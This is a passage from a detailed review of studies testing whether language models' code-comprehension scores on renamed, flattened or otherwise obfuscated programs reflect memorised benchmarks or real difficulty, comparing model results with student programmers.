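Length alone could cause some of the drop. A model that gets each statement right 95% of the time would write five correct statements in a row 77% of the time, but ten only 60% of the time. Real errors aren't independent like this, but longer programs probably do fail more often. *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's pass rate on LeetCode problems fell as its programs got longer, in both Python and Java. Length may not be the cause, since harder problems also tend to need longer programs.

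Missing information is probably the bigger problem. In the worked redis example, inlining removes the helper for null replies from the prompt, so the model has to supply the protocol's characters for them itself. A skilled C programmer who had never used redis would be stuck too.

A model that had memorised the redis source code or read the public protocol documentation might know those characters. In this example, prior knowledge of redis helps more with the rewritten task than with the original, even though the method is supposed to remove that advantage. One example can't show how often this happens across 450 functions, but it would fit the fall in the test pass rate among tasks that compiled when inlining was added to renaming.

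### What is left of the familiarity reading

The most promising evidence for familiarity is the smaller drop from renaming alone. In the worked example, the new names mean almost the same as the old ones, so the model loses little information and has no more code to write. With each function weighted equally, the three GPT models still lost 12% to 19% of their generation scores, while DeepSeek lost nothing. Familiarity with certain names would explain the GPT results fairly well, even if none of these models had memorised the target functions. Cao and colleagues saw something similar in Python, where renaming variables to synonyms affected models more than restructuring did, and restructuring sometimes raised their scores.

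This evidence has weaknesses. Some of the new names in OBFUSEVAL may not be synonyms, and faulty renaming could cause some of the compile failures. Renaming also improved GPT-3.5's results in completion, which is hard to explain if models generally depend on familiar names.

A larger study has the same ambiguity. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks that start from code, they randomly renamed a growing share of the variables in five steps and recorded the largest performance drop between consecutive steps. They call this a measure of "memorization advantage", but acknowledge that a high value can also mean the model never learned what it needed to solve the altered version.

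Their results on program repair show how hard the measure is to interpret. Defects4J, a set of 854 bugs from real Java projects, dates from 2014, and researchers have long suspected that models train on it. Sensitivity on Defects4J was only 0.2 to 0.4, against 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have learned to generalise from such bugs. But they also suggest that a model may have seen the same item so many times that it tolerates small changes to it, without understanding anything beyond those variations. If so, a small drop could come from very thorough memorisation, and a large drop could come from a lack of ability.

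The renaming results suggest that familiarity with names may be a partial cause of the drop, but OBFUSEVAL provides no direct evidence that the models had memorised these functions. The results also don't set an upper limit on the effect of familiarity as a whole. A renamed redis function still has the same description and performs the same kind of task, and a model could find both familiar.

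## Changing only the names: predicting outputs and summarising code

Compile failures make OBFUSEVAL's renaming results hard to interpret. In October 2025, Le and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models finished Python programs to read instead of asking them to write code. The models either summarised each program or predicted its output, first with the original names and then with only the names changed.

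### Two channels and four renamings

Le and colleagues distinguish two channels, structure and naming. Structure covers a program's syntax, the order in which its steps run and how values pass between them. Naming includes identifiers and comments, but they concentrated on identifiers because some programs have no comments.

If their account is right, removing the names should make a model worse at describing what a program is for, but not at predicting what it will return.

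They used four kinds of renaming. A small function that adds up prices can illustrate all of them:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total
```

The mildest uses *placeholders*, which still show whether a name belongs to a class, a method or a variable:

```python
def method1(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var1:
        var2 += var3
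    return var2
```

*Visually ambiguous* names are strings of lower-case l and capital I:

```python
def lIIlIlIl(lIIlIIll):
    lIIllIIl = 0
    for lIIlIIIl in lIIlIIll:
        lIIllIIl += lIIlIIIl
    return lIIllIIl
```

*Cross-domain* names are real words from an unrelated field, here medicine, with a short suffix:

```python
def adrenaline_fd(glucagon_d6):
    insulin_3a = 0
    for cortisol_b1 in glucagon_d6:
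        insulin_3a += cortisol_b1
    return insulin_3a
```

*Misleading* names describe something the code doesn't do:

```python
def compute_max(values):
    largest = 0
    for candidate in values:
        largest += candidate
    return largest
```

Given the list [3, 4, 5], every version returns 12. Someone who trusted the names in the last one would answer 5.

### Summaries without names

The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes that resemble ordinary software, such as a Minesweeper game, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. The four models, all from 2024 and 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o also rated each summary against a reference summary, on a scale that Le and colleagues converted to 0–100.

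| Score with original → new names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

The original Minesweeper class has names like `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, and GPT-4o correctly described it as a Minesweeper game and explained the rules for winning. After the names were changed, GPT-4o described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game.

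The fall from 87.3 to 58.7 does not measure memorisation, because renaming removes information that a summary needs. If `total_price` becomes `method1`, a reader can no longer tell from the function whether the numbers are prices or rainfall readings. The best possible summary is then "adds up a list of numbers", but a judge comparing it with a reference about prices will mark it down.

Minesweeper is a slightly different case, because an experienced programmer might recognise the game from the distinctive way the program counts neighbouring cells. GPT-4o's failure to do so is a real weakness. But recognising the game this way would depend on having seen similar programs, so familiarity can help with the renamed version as well as the original.

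Scores on LiveCodeBench barely changed after renaming. Le and colleagues report an average fall of under three points, but this is correct only if Llama's score after renaming was 80.2, the figure in their text, rather than 78.2, the figure in their table. Renaming removes less information from contest code because its variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. Standard algorithms are also often recognisable from their structure.

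In one example, they report that models described a function called `makeSmallestPalindrome` as turning a string into a palindrome "regardless of whether variables are renamed". This is less convincing than it looks, because the function may have kept its own name, which contains the answer. But the summary leaves out that the result is the *smallest* such palindrome, so the model wasn't simply paraphrasing the name.

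An earlier case study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), found much less resilience on contest code. ChatGPT could explain the original solution to a LeetCode problem about dropping eggs, but gave no useful review after the researchers renamed everything and inserted dummy code. The dummy code makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from the names.

### Missing names and false names

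An open-ended summary tests both whether the model understands the code and whether it can find the words that the reference uses. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking the model to choose between the correct description and that of an unrelated function, whose names they had used in the misleading version of the code.

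| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

When placeholders replaced the names defined inside the snippet, three of the four models chose the right description almost as well as before, so the remaining code, including the names of outside functions, was enough. Yet when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own summaries, placeholders lowered its word-overlap score from 17.81 to 14.44. It evidently found recognising the right description easier than writing one, which again suggests that much of the loss in open-ended summaries comes from losing vocabulary.

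Misleading names made the models much worse at choosing the right description. The code's structure was the same as in the placeholder version, where these three models had been right about 99% of the time, but now they picked the description that matched the false names in more than a fifth of cases. GPT-3.5 was right little more than half the time. The models had enough evidence to reject the names and often didn't, which is a failure of understanding. It isn't evidence of memorised answers, because a model that has learned that names are usually accurate would make the same mistake on code it had never seen. People may have similar trouble. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Jack Le, 2026), which compares models with human readers, also reports that adversarial renaming disrupts comprehension.

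### Predicting what a program returns

Output prediction is a stricter test because the answer doesn't depend on the names. Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches, leaving 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each model five times.

The prompt contains the program, a test with its expected value missing, and an instruction to work through the execution before filling in the value. The LiveCodeBench prompt includes a worked example with a function that doubles a string, then puts "b" before it and "a" after it. Tracing the steps for the input "hi" gives "bhihia".

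These are the Pass@1 scores:

| Benchmark and model | Original | Placeholders | Ambiguous | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder | 92.6% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
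| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Renaming lowered the score in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Llama with placeholder names on ClassEval. Ambiguous names caused the two largest falls, 23.8 points for Llama on LiveCodeBench and 20.7 points for DeepSeek on ClassEval.

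Averaged over models and renamings, output prediction on LiveCodeBench fell by about eight points, more than twice as much as summarisation. So the names mattered for tracing a program's steps but hardly mattered for explaining its purpose, which is the opposite of what the two-channel account would lead one to expect.

Le and colleagues suspect that a familiar name sometimes prompts a model to recall a stored answer. They print one case in which GPT-4o reasons step by step through an original program and its ambiguous version and correctly reaches 7.0 both times. They ask why average scores fall if models can do this. Perhaps models don't always do it, and sometimes recall an answer while appearing to reason. Written reasoning doesn't prove how a model got its answer. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which models sometimes gave flawed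 explanations for correct outputs.

### Old answers to new inputs

To tell recalled answers from computed ones, Le and colleagues changed the inputs.

Suppose a public dataset tests `total_price` on [3, 4, 5], where the correct answer is 12. A model that has memorised this pair can return 12 without adding the numbers, and the benchmark will count it as correct. If the input changes to [3, 4, 6], the correct answer is 13, and a model that still returns 12 has given a stale output.

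They had GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs, making sure that the correct output changed. They dropped programs with very few possible outputs, such as `True` or `False`, because a wrong guess could easily match the old answer there. Then they counted how often each model gave the old answer. The table sets those counts for LiveCodeBench beside the Pass@1 scores on the original inputs:

| Model | Names | Old answers to new inputs | Pass@1, original inputs |
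|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 13 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | Ambiguous | 5 | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | Misleading | 2 | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 9 | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Ambiguous | 5 | 56.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Misleading | 3 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Original | 0 | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ambiguous | 0 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Misleading | 0 | 97.2% |

This is the most direct evidence of verbatim recall so far, because executing the program correctly can't produce the old answer. A model that carelessly overlooked the changed part of the input would also answer 12. But models made more mistakes overall after renaming, so careless repeats of the old answer should have become more common too. They became rarer, which is well explained by recall that depends partly on the names.

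A few matches could still be coincidences, because contest answers are often small numbers like 0 or −1, and a wrong answer can equal the old one by chance. This may explain the two or three matches that remained under misleading names. A fall from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 9 to 5 easily could be.

The bigger limitation is that there are too few stale answers to explain the lower scores. With ambiguous names, GPT-4o gave eight fewer stale answers, or about 8% of 96 programs, while its Pass@1 fell by 14.2 points. Llama gave four fewer, about 4%, and its score fell by 23.8 points. DeepSeek gave no stale answers on LiveCodeBench, whichever names were used, and still lost 7.5 points. On ClassEval, it gave two with the original names and none with ambiguous ones, a difference that can explain little of its 20.7-point fall.

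The counts might understate recall, because changing the input removes part of what could trigger it. A model might remember that [3, 4, 5] gives 12 but add up the numbers in any other list. Recall could therefore account for more than 13 cases on the original inputs.

However, the results for misleading names make it hard to defend the recall explanation this way. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's stale answers more than ambiguous names did, yet its score barely changed. Llama shows the same pattern less strongly. If blocked recall caused most of the drop, the renaming that blocked the most recall should have lowered scores the most, but it lowered them the least.

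### Names that are hard to keep apart

Ambiguous names may lower scores for a more mundane reason, which is how they are split into tokens. Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary that favours common sequences. A common word like `total` may be a single token, whereas `lIIlIIll` probably becomes several short fragments, many of which may also appear in `lIIlIIIl`.

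To follow a variable through a loop, the model has to match each use of a name to the right earlier one and write the names correctly in its own reasoning, neither of which requires any memory of the program. If two eight-letter names differ in one letter and the model confuses them once, it gets the wrong value and carries the mistake into every later step.

These strings confuse people because l and I look alike. A model receives them as different characters, so its difficulty must have another cause, most likely how its tokeniser splits the strings. Tokenisers differ between model families, which could help explain why the same renaming on ClassEval lowered DeepSeek's score by 20.7 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.9.

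DeepSeek also kept failing there on mostly the same programs. Allowing three attempts raised its score only from 69.3% to 73.8%. This may be because certain names were awkward for it, since the renaming gives each program the same new names every time. A scoring problem could also explain it. The ClassEval prompt requires the model to copy out the whole test line with the answer filled in, so if the scorer compared entire lines, one miscopied l would make a correct output count as a failure.

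The average drops on LiveCodeBench fit the idea that readability matters more than meaning. Misleading names, which are ordinary words and easy to tell apart, lowered scores by 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 for placeholders, 9.4 for cross-domain names and 14.1 for ambiguous strings. On ClassEval, cross-domain names lowered scores by only 1.8 points, perhaps because the original names were already long, whereas on LiveCodeBench something like `glucagon_d6` might replace a single letter. The pattern doesn't hold throughout, since misleading names lowered ClassEval scores slightly more than placeholders did.

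A simple control would be to give every variable a random name that is a single, distinct token for the model under test. If the scores recovered, tokenisation would explain much of the drop from ambiguous strings. If they stayed low, the familiar names must have helped the model in some other way. Of the four renamings, placeholders come closest to this control, and they lower scores on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that tokenisation is not the full explanation. However, `var1` and `var2` are also fairly easy to mix up.

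Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as a list or a dictionary, which requires much less tracing than predicting a program's output. They used 317 cases where the nearby code settled the answer. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. So renaming does not necessarily reduce accuracy when the name is unnecessary. It may hurt output prediction because the model has to track many values over many steps. The comparison between the tasks is loose, though, because Shen and colleagues renamed only one variable in each program.

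### What the tables can support

The samples are small. Each of the 37 programs is worth 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's losses of 1.9 and 1.5 points on ClassEval amount to less than one program. Five runs reduce the noise from sampling different answers to the same question, but they don't make the 37 programs more representative. DeepSeek's 20.7-point fall, about eight programs, is harder to dismiss, as is the fact that nearly all the comparisons differ in the same direction.

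The number of cases behind the LiveCodeBench scores is also unclear. Every score matches a whole number of successes out of 147, and some, such as 98.6%, could not be an average over 96 programs with five runs each. Perhaps some programs had more than one test. If there were 147 tests in total, GPT-4o's change from 82.9% to 82.3% with misleading names is a difference of one test.

The paper's abstract reports "consistent reductions on execution tasks", but its conclusion describes the same measures as "largely invariant" except where names affect behaviour. The tables support the abstract. The discussion of LiveCodeBench overstates the effect, citing reductions "exceeding 20–30%" in several settings. Only two of the sixteen Pass@1 results on that benchmark show a relative drop above 20%, both from Llama, and neither reaches 30%.

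Le and colleagues built a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, by applying all four renamings to ClassEval. They recommend it as a more reliable measure of execution reasoning because it removes names that might trigger recall. Judging by the stale-output test, it does make memorised answers harder to retrieve. They also say that it "reduces inflated performance gaps", but if that refers to gaps between models, their results don't support it. The best and worst models were 16.0 points apart on the original programs, and further apart under three of the four renamings.

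A low score on ClassEval-Obf is also ambiguous. The model may be unable to reason about the program, or it may lose track of names like `lIIlIIll`. Changing the inputs while keeping the original names avoids this problem, because it makes a memorised answer wrong without making the program harder to read.

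## Programmers and models on the same obfuscated functions

If strings like `lIIlIIll` make a program hard for a model to follow, renamed or restructured code may be hard for people too. Testing people on the same functions can check this. Someone who has never seen a function can't remember its output, so if people also do worse after a rewrite, at least part of the drop probably comes from the rewritten code being harder to read.

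Comparing models with people can also expose memorisation, when a model solves problems that people couldn't. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) reports that models could solve programming and maths problems whose text was too garbled for a human reader and lacked key instructions. They couldn't do this with problems published after their training data ended, so they had probably seen the older ones.

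A programmer who has read thousands of loops with a counter called `total` may also be slower with an odd name just because it is unfamiliar. So although a human baseline rules out recall of a particular function, it can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from intrinsic difficulty.

### Five versions of twenty functions

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the outputs of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The functions came from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval that covers several programming languages. Each function came in five versions:

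- The *original* kept its variable names, but the function itself was called `myFunct`, so even the baseline lacked one useful name.
- The *renamed* version had uninformative names such as `var_bc5a`.
- The *misleadingly renamed* version had names that suggested the wrong purpose.
- The *flattened* version kept the names and changed the control flow.
- The last version was both renamed and flattened.

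Flattening the `total_price` function from the previous section could give this:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    state = 0
    while state != 3:
        if state == 0:        # set up
            total, i = 0, 0
            state = 2
        elif state == 1:      # add one price
            total += prices[i]
            i += 1
            state = 2
        elif state == 2:      # any prices left?
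            state = 1 if i < len(prices) else 3
    return total
```

For the list [3, 4, 5], this still returns 12, but it runs the outer loop eight times. A reader has to track `state` as well as the running total.

### What the students got right

The students gave 600 answers, about six for each version of each function:

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 67 (43.3%) | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 53 of 131 (40.5%) |
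| Renamed | 10 of 47 (21.3%) | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 41 of 106 (38.7%) |
| Misleadingly renamed | 16 of 61 (26.2%) | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 46 of 121 (38.0%) |
| Flattened | 16 of 62 (25.8%) | 26 of 61 (42.6%) | 42 of 123 (34.1%) |
| Renamed and flattened | 10 of 63 (15.9%) | 27 of 56 (48.2%) | 37 of 119 (31.1%) |

Overall accuracy fell by 9.4 points from the original to the hardest version, a relative drop of 23%. This is fairly weak evidence that obfuscation reduced accuracy, because even if every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

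The average also combines opposite results from the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell by 27.4 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. In Python, accuracy was lowest on the original code and rose by 10.7 points on the hardest version.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, whereas unhelpful names made them trace the code. On one function, students who saw the original names found the right words but missed that the output was a list, and accuracy improved after renaming. This explanation is plausible, but the Python gains could also be noise. The number of answers per version was uneven, so some versions may have had a larger share of easy functions. Different tools also obfuscated the Python and JavaScript code, which may partly explain why the results differ between the languages.

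The response times are more convincing. Students took an average of 140 seconds on original code and about a minute longer on the obfuscated versions. Plain renaming, which leaves the program's structure unchanged, was enough to add the extra minute, so ordinary names seem to save time even for people with no memory of the function. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, probably because some students trusted the names and answered too quickly.

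In the follow-up model study, the most experienced students did best on misleadingly renamed code, with 15 of 27 answers correct (55.6%), 11 of 16 in Python and 4 of 11 in JavaScript. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 72%. These "experts" were undergraduates who reported more than a year of experience.

Experience did seem to help in Python more generally. Students with no Python experience got 32.1% of the Python questions right, compared with 50.8% for those with up to a year and 52.2% for those with more. In JavaScript the corresponding rise, from 25.0% to 30.3%, was not statistically significant. *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*, by Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues, had already cast doubt on whether experience helps with obfuscated code. Their experiment, with 66 students, partly replicated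 older studies in which students acted as attackers trying to reverse engineer a program.

### Seven small models on the same tasks

In June 2026, Jack Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the students' tasks to seven language models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* Four were reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The others were the general instruction-following model Llama 3.1 and two models specialised in code.

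| Solver | Original | Renamed | Misleading | Flattened | Renamed and flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 39% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 64% | 64% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45% | 44% | 34% | 38% | 33% |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction) | 16% | 23% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
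| CodeLlama 7B (code) | 12% | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (code) | 9% | 13% | 13% | 12% | 12% |

All seven models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and SmolLM3-3B scored high enough for a drop to be informative. On the hardest version, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B fell from 63.8% to 56.2% and SmolLM3-3B from 45.0% to 33.0%. Plain renaming barely lowered these two models' scores, although it lowered most scores for the much larger models in the previous section.

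Llama and DeepSeek-Coder improved under plain renaming. Llama's whole gain came from JavaScript, where its score rose from 10% to 30%. Its Python score fell from 21% to 16%. With scores this low, a few guessable functions could account for much of the change.

The scores are averages over many prompts, and twice as many of those prompts encouraged a quick answer as encouraged careful thought, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that a model couldn't do the task. Phi-4 Mini got none of the 20 original functions right with the basic prompt, but got 13 right when the prompt included a worked example and an instruction to reason carefully. With that same prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B scored 65% on the originals and 80% on the hardest version, so whether its score fell or rose depended on the prompt.

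HumanEval is public, so these models may well have trained on the functions. If their scores fell mainly because they had memorised the functions, they should have lost clearly more than the students. On the hardest version, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B lost 7.6 points (a relative drop of 12%), less than the students, while SmolLM3-3B lost 12.0 points (27%), slightly more. These results show no sign of a large memory effect. But the evidence is weak, because the students' drop is very uncertain and replacing the function name had already removed a likely trigger for recall.

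Misleading names lowered scores for both students and models in JavaScript, where the students lost 17 points and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, the models' scores fell while the students' rose, though the students' gain may not be real. Overall, the students lost 2.4 points, compared with 12.0 and 10.8 for the two stronger models.

### Do people and models struggle with the same tasks?

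Jack Le's team also checked whether the tasks that students found hard were hard for the models. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship. Correlations with the students were between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three, too low to distinguish from zero.

The paper interprets this as a sign that reasoning models approximate human sensitivity to code complexity. A simpler explanation may be that some code is harder for both people and models, regardless of obfuscation. A function with a long calculation is hard in all five versions, and both the students and the two strongest models did better in Python than in JavaScript. Such differences would produce a positive correlation even if obfuscation affected people and models in completely different ways.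 Comparing how much accuracy on each function changed after obfuscation would be more informative, but with only about six human answers per version, the comparison would be very noisy.

Phi-4 Mini matched the students' ranking best, with a correlation of 0.47, but got only 3% to 6% of answers right, so a correlation can be poor evidence of ability. The few tasks it solved were probably ones that most people found easy. A student and a model can also fail on the same long loop for different reasons. The student might lose patience, for example, while the model might copy a value incorrectly. Similar difficulty patterns are therefore compatible with similar understanding but don't prove it.

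Brain recordings give somewhat better evidence of shared difficulty. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, studied short code patterns that are valid but tend to trip people up. For example, `R = 3 + V1++` uses a variable and increases it in one step, where a clearer version would take two lines. They measured the perplexity of each version for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code model. For a text T of n tokens, perplexity is

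PPL(T) = (1 / Pr(T))^(1/n)

where Pr(T) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Less predictable code has higher perplexity.

In the confusing versions, perplexity correlated with a brain response that earlier researchers had recorded in programmers and linked to confusion (ρ = 0.47). The correlation was close to zero in the clean versions (ρ = 0.05). Abdelsalam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were slower and less accurate on higher-perplexity code than on lower-perplexity code that did the same thing.

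These results make it harder to separate familiarity from difficulty. Perplexity depends on what a model learned from its training data, so the results suggest that code unfamiliar to a model is often hard for people too. If programmers and models both have trouble with an obfuscated function, the cause may be its complexity, its unusual appearance or both.

### Why counting states says little about difficulty

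Flattening lowered the students' overall accuracy more than either kind of renaming did. Nguyen and colleagues found that difficulty also rose fastest with function length in the two flattened versions, which makes sense because a longer function has more blocks to connect.

In the model study, Jack Le's team measured this kind of complexity by counting dispatcher states. The dispatcher is the part of a flattened function that chooses the next block, and each numbered block counts as one state. The flattened `total_price` above has three states, not counting the value that ends the loop.

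Their abstract describes performance as degrading "in proportion to state-space complexity", but the correlation in Python was only −0.196. A straight-line relationship with the number of states would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy (the correlation squared).

One likely reason is that the number of states doesn't show how much work an input requires. `total_price` always has three states, but its outer loop runs eight times with three prices and 62 times with thirty. *Critical Thinking* (2025) separated the number of states from the number of steps using finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read an input. The reasoning length that gave the best results rose strongly with the number of steps the machine took, and only weakly with the number of states. The number of executed steps might therefore predict accuracy on flattened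 code better than the number of blocks.

### Does longer reasoning mean more effort?

People take longer on problems that need more effort. For a reasoning model, the closest equivalent may be the number of tokens it writes before answering. De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the two measures on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and visual puzzles. The models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

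Jack Le's team measured reasoning length on a separate, larger set of output-prediction questions that only the models answered. Questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy (ρ = −0.52). Correct answers used an average of 911 tokens on original code and 976 on flattened code, only about 7% more. The students' response times had risen by roughly 40%, although on different programs.

Correct answers to the hardest version were shorter again, at 938 tokens. The researchers suspect that only the simplest programs, which need less reasoning, could still be solved at that level. Wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones at every level, but the difference was not significant after controlling for the program and the model.

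Longer reasoning may not mean that a model is working harder, either. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. This let them compare the length of its reasoning with the exact number of operations each maze required. The two correlated fairly well on new mazes of the kind used in training, but not on one very different kind. Even on grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases, and it sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

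This makes it hard to use reasoning length to separate difficulty from familiarity. A model might write more about a flattened function because the function has more steps to trace, or because it looks unlike the training data.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) challenged the MIT result in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the original tasks, sometimes removing the reasoning altogether, and its accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people found double-digit addition harder. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may write more on hard problems because their training data pairs such problems with longer solutions.

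In the obfuscation study, the two strongest models did much worse under tight token limits. They may have needed to write out the steps, or they may only have run out of tokens before stating an answer.

Text length is another complication because flattened code usually takes longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), longer items took people longer to answer (r = 0.669). After removing the effect of length, the researchers still found a strong match between response times and gpt-oss-120b's token counts. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match, though o4-mini showed some. Token counts are also a rough measure because some tokens may take more internal computation than others, as *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) points out.

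### Confident mistakes under misleading names

Misleading names often fooled students who answered quickly. Jack Le's team looked for a similar failure in models by counting wrong answers to which the model had assigned a high probability. They related these errors to how far the new names shifted the code's apparent meaning and how strongly individual names disrupted the model's predictions.

| Misleadingly renamed code | Answers | Accuracy | Confident errors |
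|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both measures | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Largest shift in meaning | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Strongest disruption from names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| High on both | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

The paper concludes that misleading names trigger confident errors only when both features are present. The accuracy figures support some kind of combined effect, but the evidence on confidence is weak because the 10.0% represents eight answers and strong disruption alone gave a rate nearly as high.

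Misleading names didn't generally make the models more confident in their wrong answers. Compared with plain renaming, confidence in wrong answers was higher on 24 of the 50 tasks and lower on 26. The two code-specialised models in this comparison mostly became less confident, as did SmolLM3-3B, a reasoning model. Two other reasoning models, both derived from DeepSeek-R1, mostly became more confident.

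## Which models keep their scores, and whether memory can explain it

Most of the small models in the student comparison scored too low on the original functions for a drop to mean much. Some larger models do well on ordinary code and only slightly worse when it is obfuscated. Perhaps they can work out what a program does however it is written. But many benchmarks are old and public, so a strong model might also recognise a problem despite the obfuscation. A steady score would then come partly from memory, which obfuscation is supposed to rule out.

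### Thirteen models on 250 Java programs

*The Code Barrier* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and eleven open models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters on 250 Java problems from CodeNet, a public collection of more than 14 million code samples from programming-contest sites.

For each problem, they chose the most complex of about 300 available solutions, removed the comments and made three obfuscated versions. One had meaningless variable names, another had dead code (extra lines that never run or have no effect), and in the third a tool encrypted the literals, the numbers and strings written directly into a program. In the leap-year function, for example, `year % 400` could become `year % (395 ^ 27)`, where `^` combines the binary digits of the two numbers to give 400. A reader who would have recognised the calendar rule from 4, 100 and 400 now has to calculate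 those numbers first.

Renaming lowered the average share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 percentage points, encrypting literals by 21.4, and adding dead code by about 6. GPT-4o's share fell by about 7 points with renaming and about 20 with encrypted literals, but its 58.8% on encrypted literals was still the top score. Nikiema and colleagues applied each change separately, so the study compares three kinds of obfuscation and doesn't test increasing amounts of it, although the abstract describes a decline "as obfuscation complexity increases".

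The size of these drops is uncertain because the procedure changed along with the code. Each model described the original programs itself. For the obfuscated programs, according to the paper's methods section, each model first rewrote the code in readable form, and GPT-4o then described the result. The judges also changed, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude and a DeepSeek reasoning model. A description failed if either judge gave it a similarity score below 0.5, so one stricter judge could have lowered the results without any change in the models' understanding. Comparisons between the three kinds of obfuscation are safer because all three used the same procedure.

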